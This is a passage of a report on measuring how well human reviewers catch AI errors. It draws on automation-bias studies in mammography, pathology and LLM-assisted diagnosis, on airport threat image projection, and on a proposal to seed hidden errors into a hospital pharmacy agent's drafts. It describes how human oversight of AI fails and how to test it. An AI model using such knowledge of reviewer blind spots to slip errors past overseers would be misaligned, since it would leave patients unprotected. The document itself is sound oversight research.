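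Other evidence can make it more or less likely that the draft caused a miss. The draft is a likely cause if the pharmacist typed "check kidney dose" and deleted it after seeing that the draft listed no such problem, but a less likely one if the pharmacist was called away halfway through the file. Asking the pharmacist afterwards is less useful, since they can only guess what they would have noticed alone. A hospital can use the total to judge the agent, but it shouldn't use the study to decide whether the agent or the pharmacist was to blame for a particular miss.

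### Experiments with wrong marks on mammograms

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a study in which 20 readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with CAD output. Half of the sets showed cancer, and the researchers chose them so that CAD was wrong about 50% of the cancers, an unusually large share. The results surprised the researchers, so they had 19 other readers judge the same films without CAD. The readers with CAD caught a smaller share of the cancers than the readers without it, and the gap was widest for cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly.

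The second group came later, so readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those in the second may have been more skilled. But skill alone is a poor explanation, because better readers should also have had a clear advantage on the cancers that CAD marked correctly.

The harm may also be limited to a few people. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, analyzed readings made with and without CAD and grouped the readers by how well they distinguished cancers from healthy films. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), CAD raised the share of cancers caught by 1.6 percentage points for the less discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating. An average over all readers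 would have nearly hidden this loss, which matters to a hospital that gives its hardest files to its best pharmacist.

However, splitting readers by ability can create a false effect. Some readers score highest partly by luck, and they will tend to do worse next time with or without the agent's help. The pharmacist study can avoid this by using the first unaided reading to rank the pharmacists and the second unaided reading to measure the draft's effect.

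In a study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists using a modern AI program missed 39 of the 307 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had missed. The aided reading always came second, and the radiologists did not repeat the unaided reading. If all 16 gains were due to ordinary inconsistency between readings, a similar number of the losses probably were too, and the program would account for the remaining 23 or so. The radiologists withdrew their flags more readily when the signs were subtle. In one of the two reading positions, they withdrew 29% of the flags on films with distorted tissue but only 8% of those on films with calcium deposits. Most of the withdrawn flags were false alarms, so the program's influence was useful as well as harmful.

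### Experiments with wrong AI advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from an AI program. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
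|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap of 37 to 60 points overstates the harm, because it compares accuracy with wrong suggestions to accuracy with right ones, not to accuracy without suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of the films correctly without suggestions, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a program in clinical use would be, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that even very experienced radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but it is a poor guide to how many diagnoses they would get wrong at work.

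In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening program judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI program. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median catch rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

Part of that fall may reflect a general reluctance to recall patients in the second round. On the 14 healthy cases that the program wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, although people who simply followed the marks would have cleared fewer. The program's scores may explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case whose marks had suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area without the program, but only two did with it. A low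 score could have reassured readers about a film that already worried them, and the absence of a mark could have reassured them even more. But the aided round always came second, so practice or a change of habit could also have made readers more reluctant to recall patients. A second unaided round would have helped separate these explanations.

Wrong marks can also cause false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan with and without an AI program, at least four weeks apart, and the program put a false mark on half of the scans. Without the program, the three least experienced readers were certain that the falsely marked spot was healthy in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they were certain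 in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up scan 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program.

The aneurysm study concentrated on false marks, so it provides little evidence about missed aneurysms. But many of the radiologists assumed that the program's makers had tuned it to catch as many aneurysms as possible, and they worried little about any it might miss. Pharmacists who trusted the agent's draft in the same way would have little reason to look for anything it missed.

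For advice from a language model, the best evidence comes from a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three cases. Scores averaged 85% with the original recommendations and 73% with the altered ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20).

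That average includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the groups differed by about 28 points on those. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to the medical summary service NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did could have been about 40 points. But the trial had no group working without AI. Some physicians who received sound advice may have been right because of it, so the trial can't show how many diagnoses the other group missed because of the bad advice.

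A second pathology experiment found a much lower rate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI program's estimate. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of genetic test. Of the 560 aided answers, 38 (7%) had moved from the right side to the wrong side in line with the program, and 29 had moved from wrong to right. Yet the average error fell with the program's help, for example from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time limit. Estimates can therefore become more accurate on average without improving the decisions that depend on them.

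Some of the 38 errors might have occurred without the program, because someone who estimates 27% one day could easily say 23% two weeks later. The participants didn't repeat the unaided estimates, so the number of estimates that would have crossed the threshold anyway is unknown. Rosbach and colleagues' description of the errors as unlikely to have occurred without the program is therefore too strong.

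### Why the rates run from 7% to most cases

Much of the difference between these rates comes from the denominator. The same invented results for the pharmacists can give a rate of 8% or 45%. The table shows both rates next to similar published figures.

| What the researchers count | Out of | Pharmacists | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost | All aided readings | 120 of 1,440 (8%) | Rosbach and colleagues: 38 of 560 (7%) |
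| Right answers lost | Readings where the machine was wrong | 120 of 480 (25%) | Guo and colleagues: 12 of 120 (10%) |
| Right answers lost | Readings where the machine was wrong and the person had been right alone | 120 of 336 (36%) | Guo and colleagues: 12 of at most 39 (at least 31%) |
| All wrong answers | Readings where the machine was wrong | 216 of 480 (45%) | Dratsch and colleagues: 55% to 80% |

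The first of these rates depends heavily on how often the machine is wrong. If only one draft in 100 hid a hazard and the pharmacists still lost the same 25% of those catches, the rate would fall from 8% to 0.25% of all readings. In the lung trial, where the model was seldom wrong, the 12 harmful changes made up 0.2% of all readings.

Case difficulty also matters, because a person can lose a right answer only on a case they would have got right alone. When a real program fails on hard cases, people often accept its wrong answers but have few right answers to lose. They have many more to lose when researchers put wrong advice on ordinary cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes measuring how much clinicians' errors overlap with a model's before a hospital adopts it, by comparing their unaided answers with the model's on the same cases. In the paper's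 invented example of 1,000 cases, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The clinicians can therefore lose at most about 60 right answers to wrong advice, since they would probably get the other 15 wrong anyway.

The studies also make different comparisons. Dratsch and Qazi compared bad advice with good advice, while Taib compared aided readings with earlier unaided ones. Some of the published losses include readers' ordinary inconsistency, which none of the experiments described here measured by repeating the unaided reading. The most useful figure for a hospital is the net fall in how often readers catch hazards that the agent omitted.

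### Time, gaze, confidence and opened pages

A hospital could collect some indirect signs of overreliance without knowing the right answers. Time is the easiest to record but hard to interpret. With AI, the radiologists studied by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took 13 seconds per examination instead of 21 and caught fewer cancers. In the aneurysm study, the average time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, but the catch rate rose from 88% to 97%. A pharmacist who finishes sooner with the draft may have skipped the lab results or found them faster.

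Eye tracking gives some idea of why people miss things by showing where they look. When Taib's readers examined cancers that the program had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second, compared with 0.47 without the program. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers interpret this as reduced search effort. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while the catch rate fell by almost half, so a hospital could hardly use gaze to identify the misses.

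Readers' gaze can also change when their work improves. The study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tracked the eyes of twelve radiologists as they read mammograms with and without AI. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that AI improved their accuracy and helped them give more attention to suspicious areas.

Confidence is a worse guide to these misses. Average confidence rose with AI in both pathology studies, from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10 among the lung pathologists and from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 among those estimating tumor cells. In the tumor-cell study, people who were more confident in an aided answer had moved further toward the program's estimate, while more experienced people had moved less. High confidence may therefore show only that the person and the AI agree. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers who missed a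 silent defect were about as confident as those who fixed it.

A record of which pages people opened is more useful, because it shows whether a reviewer could have seen the evidence. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 92 radiologists in which the AI's suggestions were hidden behind a button, as were heatmaps, colored overlays showing which areas had supposedly led to the suggestion. The researchers recorded when each radiologist opened them. Researchers could likewise record whether each pharmacist opened the kidney results. If pharmacists opened them in 90% of files when working alone but in 60% with the draft, the draft probably caused misses by cutting the search short. If pharmacists opened the results equally often, they may have seen them and trusted the draft instead.

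Such records also show who saw the machine's advice. Roy and colleagues ran a small experiment in which AI models, not people, received false findings about medical images. One model answered 15 cases correctly before it could request a finding, then changed three of those answers, a rate of 20%. But it requested the false finding in only eight of those cases, so the rate among cases where it could have been misled was 37.5%. Likewise, a case in which a pharmacist never opens the draft provides no evidence that pharmacists can resist a bad one.

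### Remedies, and the risk of rejecting good advice

The most promising remedy is to have people judge each case before they see the machine's output. In laboratory searches for rare cancers on mammograms, people who searched first and saw CAD marks afterwards missed fewer cancers than those who saw them from the start, with no rise in false alarms. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment first or work in parallel with the model, and that hospitals treat any disagreement as a warning.

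However, pharmacists who judge first would have to read every file in full, which would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save. They might also become attached to their first answers. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did slightly worse when they answered first, though the difference could be due to chance. A hospital could require an independent first check only for high-risk patients, such as those with failing kidneys.

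Explanations and warnings have helped less. Rezazade Mehrizi's team had the 92 radiologists judge both breasts in 15 mammogram examinations, where 8 of the AI's 30 suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists could also open a heatmap, either alone or with a list of the features behind the suggestion. In a second experiment, some first watched a video that praised medical AI, criticized it or did both. The radiologists tended to follow right and wrong suggestions alike, and neither the explanations nor the videos changed this much. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, so better explanations might still help.

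Training hasn't solved the problem either. All the physicians in Qazi's trial had taken the course on AI, and faulty advice still lowered their scores. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the drop. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which diagnostic errors did not fall after medical students were taught cognitive forcing, a set of habits for questioning one's first impression. An RSNA press release about the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions, but the experiment tested neither idea. Taib's results are a reason for caution about showing probabilities, since low scores may have reassured readers too much.

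Any remedy that makes people more skeptical can also make them reject correct output, as doctors in the kidney trial often did. In the lung trial, the final diagnosis was wrong in about 340 readings where the model's prediction was right, compared with 93 in which pathologists matched a wrong prediction. Rosbach and colleagues also thought their participants seemed reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their own estimates.

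The pharmacist study should therefore include drafts that correctly list a real hazard, and count how often pharmacists dismiss it. In the earlier example of 1,000 hazards, a stern warning about the agent might recover all 15 catches lost because of the drafts. But if the warning also made pharmacists dismiss another 2% of the 900 hazards that the drafts listed correctly, they would lose 18 catches, three more than they recovered.

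## Carrying the results over to real work

The hospital can learn from the pharmacist study how much the agent's draft changes the catch rate in a study session. On the ward, where a missed overdose can kill someone, fear of harming a patient should make pharmacists more careful than they were in the study, but interruptions and a heavy workload probably make them less careful. Colleagues could raise or lower the catch rate, since a second person may notice what the first one missed, or each may assume that the other has checked. After six months of mostly sound drafts, the pharmacists will also have habits that they could not have formed in three study sessions.

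A heavy workload can lower performance within minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for aviation security, describes a study of airport baggage screeners whose catch rate began to fall after ten minutes when they were busy. It fell by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on. Pharmacists who set their own pace in a study would probably not show this decline.

### The laboratory effect

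Professionals may perform differently in a study than they do on the same cases at work. Gur and colleagues measured this difference in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008). Nine experienced radiologists read mammograms that they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. Both sets contained more cancers than usual. On average, the radiologists made worse decisions in the laboratory than they had in the clinic, and their laboratory decisions varied more from one radiologist to another. If pharmacists behave the same way, a study would understate how well they do on the ward and exaggerate the differences between them.

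Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found a smaller effect. Ten Australian experts each reread about 200 mammograms from their own past work. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their test answers and clinical decisions agreed at 0.72 to 0.73 when they had the patient's earlier mammograms, and at 0.69 when they didn't. Five other experts read one set twice under identical test conditions, and their two readings agreed at 0.77, so most of the disagreement between test and clinic was ordinary inconsistency. Soh and colleagues also note that in two earlier comparisons where readers did better in the clinic, the clinic readers had computer-aided detection or extra images that the test lacked.

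The experts seemed to catch more cancers in the test than in the clinic, but the choice of cases could explain this. The researchers aimed for half of the cancers in each expert's set to be ones that expert had missed at work. On a set that met this target, the expert's clinical catch rate was 50% by design, and the expert would probably have caught more on a second reading in either setting.

Individual readers' scores carry over to real work less well than averages do. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, compared 83 American radiologists' test scores with their clinical records. On tests with 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, the correlation between radiologists' catch rates on the test and in clinical practice was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69). On tests with 30 cancers, it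 was close to zero.

Chance weakens such correlations, because the clinical catch rates came from an average of only 26 cancers per radiologist. But a test with 30 cancers should give a more precise score than one with 15, so chance is a poor explanation for why the correlation was weaker with 30. The group averages matched more closely. Radiologists caught 72% to 83% of the cancers in the tests, and those who had read the same films in the clinic, mostly other radiologists, had caught 73% to 83%.

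### Threat image projection at airports

Many airports use threat image projection to measure how well screeners detect weapons during ordinary work. Software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it; otherwise, someone searches the bag. The artificial items also keep threats from becoming so rare that screeners stop finding them, and they give screeners feedback that real work seldom provides.

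Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many artificial threats a screener must see before the score is reliable. Reliability here is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. If a score has reliability r, a score based on k times as many tests has reliability

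r_k = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

In the first six months, 93 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Decisions with consequences for the individual need a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 tests per screener. By the last six months, even 0.7 took 189 tests, because nearly everyone was scoring well and screeners differed less from one another.

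Based on these figures, live seeding would be a poor way to judge individual pharmacists. If a hospital seeds one draft in 100, a pharmacist who checks 40 drafts a day on 200 days a year will encounter 80 seeded errors a year. If pharmacists' scores behave like the screeners' did at first, a year's scores would have a reliability of only 0.67. The twelve pharmacists together would encounter 960 seeded errors a year, enough to track the average catch rate and notice a large drop.

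Airport screeners who scored higher on artificial threats were also better at finding real ones. The airport ran covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 tests. The odds of finding it rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on artificial threats. But scores on artificial threats were higher overall, so a screener who finds 90% of them will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats.

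### How artificial threats can mislead

Some of the artificial threats that software inserts into X-ray images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their airport. They judged that 34% contained a visual flaw, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed a scene that made no sense, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag.

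The flaws probably distort the scores only a little. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 other screeners on the same images. The screeners caught a threat about 6.5 percentage points more often when it lay at an odd angle to everything around it, but only one image in six had this flaw. Without it, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Easy hiding places had a much larger effect: when the researchers left out threats in uncluttered baggage, the catch rate fell by about 10 points. A hospital that seeds only easily spotted hazards would overstate its pharmacists' catch rate in the same way, even if every seeded draft looked authentic.

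People also learn the test items. Bassetti (2018) spent months observing airport security guards, who showed each new artificial threat to nearby colleagues. One guard correctly flagged an image that she and a colleague knew as "the three balls", although neither knew what the object was. Her score went up, but she had learned to recognize a picture and might not recognize the same object from another angle.

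In autumn 2013, the guards' employer began imposing unpaid extra hours or a pay cut on anyone who caught less than 80% of the artificial threats in a month. A new set of images had also added everyday items such as nail files and small bottles of liquid. The guards responded by pressing the button for nearly every bag, which slowed the queue but protected their scores because the company counted only misses. One guard told Bassetti that worrying about artificial sweets made it easier to forget the knife. The guards complained to the labor inspectorate, and the company replaced the punishments with extra training.

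### Safeguards for seeding errors into live work

Evans and colleagues added 100 mammograms to a screening service, which showed that researchers can seed known cases into hospital work. Those cases needed no treatment decision. Seeding an error into a current patient's draft is more dangerous, because the pharmacist may miss it.

The safest way to seed an error is probably to have the software temporarily hide a correct warning. A pharmacist who notices the hazard phones the doctor about a real problem, so nobody's time is wasted. If the pharmacist approves the draft without noticing the hazard, the software immediately restores the warning and blocks the medicines until the pharmacist has dealt with it. Inventing a warning would be worse, because a doctor might stop a treatment that the patient needs.

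Removal of the planted error has to work even when other things fail. The hospital's main record should contain the complete draft at all times, and the altered version should appear only on one pharmacist's screen. A timer should restore the missing warning if the pharmacist leaves the file open, and the software should never alter drafts for urgent patients. A software team can take a similar precaution by planting a defect in a copy of a proposed change and blocking that copy from being merged. If the defect reached shared code, other programmers might build on it before anyone removed it.

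Completely invented patients avoid the danger but are harder to disguise. Airport screening software can similarly show a prepared image of a whole bag that doesn't exist, but this works only where screeners can't see the real bags. For the same reason, invented patient files would work only for pharmacists who check drafts away from the ward.

Staff should agree to the seeding beforehand, knowing that it will happen but not when, and an ethics committee should decide what to tell patients. Someone outside the pharmacists' line of management should hold the individual scores, and the hospital should use those scores only to offer training. The hospital should also count false alarms, which the guards' employer ignored.

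Feedback also carries a risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see that a bag contains no artificial threat may assume it is safe. Pharmacists who learn that they have found the seeded error could likewise stop looking, so the software should ask them to finish checking the file. Seeding also makes errors more common, which probably keeps people alert. The measured catch rate therefore applies to a ward where seeding continues, and it may fall if the hospital stops seeding.

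### Field trials in breast screening

Even a perfect seeding program would measure only whether people catch errors. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers have to compare whole ways of working. The Swedish MASAI trial, a leading example for modern AI in breast screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, according to Lund University, the AI scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas.

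The trial's final results appeared in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The table combines them with the trial's earlier results, as reported by Sánchez.

| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Catch rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |
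| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The detection rate rose with no increase in false alarms, so the radiologists had not simply become more willing to recall women. The AI group also needed 44% less reading by radiologists. These results are much better than those of older CAD, which did little for patients in American clinics.

The interval cancers are the most important result, because they include the cancers that screening missed. The trial showed that AI was non-inferior on interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data don't establish that AI reduced them. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or never have caused symptoms. The trial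 did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how much the earlier detection helped.

ScreenTrustCAD, a study of about 55,000 women at one Stockholm hospital, shows in more detail how radiologists treat AI flags. Two radiologists and an AI program assessed each mammogram, and radiologists discussed every case that any of the three had flagged. They recalled a smaller share of the women flagged only by the AI than of those flagged only by one radiologist. However, among the women recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more likely to have cancer.

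Radiologists may have been too skeptical of the AI, which is the opposite of automation bias. But they may also have picked out the most suspicious cases it flagged and correctly dismissed the rest, which would produce the same pattern. Only follow-up of the women whose flags were dismissed can distinguish between these explanations.

A trial like MASAI includes the busy days, habits and colleagues that a reader study leaves out, and it can measure patient outcomes. But because MASAI tested several changes together, it can't show how much of the gain came from the AI's marks and how much from having two radiologists read high-risk mammograms. It also can't show how often a radiologist dropped a correct suspicion because the AI had marked nothing. A reader study can answer such questions because the researchers know where the errors are and can have the same person judge the same case with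 and without the AI. A reader study is also faster, since interval cancers take up to two years to appear, and an agent's developers might release several new versions in that time.

### Loss of unaided skill

People who use AI every day may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy. According to Sánchez, doctors working without AI found adenomas, a common type of polyp, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. In a randomized trial elsewhere, a similar program raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% while doctors were using it. AI could therefore improve people's work while they use it and still leave them less able to work without it.

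The 6-point fall comes from a single before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain some of it. Sánchez treats it as a signal that needs confirmation, which seems right. The possible loss of skill still matters for oversight, because a pharmacist who can no longer find an overdose alone will struggle to notice when the agent misses one.

Skill loss can also make an agent look safer over time. Suppose that when the hospital adopts the agent, the pharmacists catch 70% of the hidden hazards alone and 60% with the draft. Two years later, they catch 62% alone and 58% with the draft. The draft now appears to cause a loss of 4 points instead of 10, but the pharmacists catch fewer hazards either way. The hospital should therefore compare later results with the original unaided catch rate as well as the current one. To make this possible, the researchers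 can set aside a random portion of the files before the first study and lock it away for later. Regular days without the agent might preserve the pharmacists' skill, and would at least prepare them for a system failure.

### What overseers do besides reviewing

The reader study assumes that oversight begins when the agent hands over its work, but the 17 software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* started much earlier. Before giving an agent a task, some wrote standing instructions or listed files it must never delete. They then planned the work with the agent and split it into pieces small enough to check. They seldom watched the agent while it was running, partly because the pieces were so small, and they reviewed the finished code last.

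Improving the steps before review can prevent as much harm as improving the review. Suppose an agent omits hazards in 30 of every 1,000 drafts and pharmacists catch 60% of them, so 12 get through. If clearer instructions halve the omissions, only 6 get through. Through reviewing alone, the pharmacists would have to catch 80% to get the same result. A hospital should therefore test the agent with the instructions its staff will use, and count how many errors reach the patient as well as the share that reviewers catch.

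The developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed code. Each one suggests a kind of error to seed.

| Developers' shortcut | Error that could get past it | Example for the pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | The agent skips a step in a sound plan | The plan includes checking kidney results, but the agent never opens them |
| Treat passing tests as proof | A fault that the tests don't cover | The draft passes an automatic check for drug combinations but omits an overdose |
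| Skim the summary | One wrong detail in a tidy account | A dose in milligrams that should be in micrograms |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | A mistake that takes special knowledge to see | An omitted warning about a rare cancer drug |

One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though both agents could make the same mistake. Asking an agent to fix something created more work, because the agent might change other parts of the code, so the developer had to review everything again. An oversight study could reproduce this situation by giving pharmacists a corrected draft that contains a new error.

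In these interviews, experienced users described how they work, but the interviews didn't measure how many errors they miss. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had ample budgets and good tools. The shortcuts they described are still a strong reason to let people review as they usually do during a study, because instructions to read every line would produce a higher catch rate than people achieve at work.

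### When a new version needs a new study

A hospital can begin testing an update without any pharmacists. Researchers run the old and new versions on the same files, compare both sets of outputs with the reference standard and check what has changed. As in any retest, some of the files should be new to the developers.

| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The agent makes the same kinds of error no more often, and the drafts look the same | Rely on the earlier study for now, and audit a sample of ordinary drafts |
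| New kinds of error appear, or familiar ones become harder to see | Run a new reader study with those errors |
| The drafts have a different wording or layout | Compare the old and new drafts in a reader study |
| The agent can now act, for example by changing a prescription | Study the whole way of working before it acts on real prescriptions |
| Nothing in the agent, but the patients, drugs or laboratory system have changed | Audit ordinary drafts, and run a new study if the errors have changed |

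The case in the last row is easy to forget because no update prompts anyone to test the agent. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. They found an AUC of only 0.63, a problem that routine use had not exposed.

An improved agent can also lower the catch rate, since reviewers will meet fewer errors and may trust it more. A lower catch rate alone is no reason to reject the agent, because fewer errors may still get through. If an update halves the hidden hazards from 10 to 5 per 1,000 drafts and the pharmacists' catch rate falls from 55% to 40%, the number they miss still falls from 4.5 to 3. The catch rate would have to fall to 10% before they missed 4.5 again. But if the remaining errors are the most dangerous ones, a much smaller drop could leave patients worse off,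 so the hospital should weight the misses by severity.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require a test with seeded errors.

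These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which include many medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The pharmacists' agent would probably fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device.

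A stop button and a training certificate show that pharmacists can intervene, but a measured catch rate is better evidence that they notice when they should. As of December 2026, the hospital would have 20 months before the later date, which is enough time to run the pharmacist study, try out live seeding and retest after an update.
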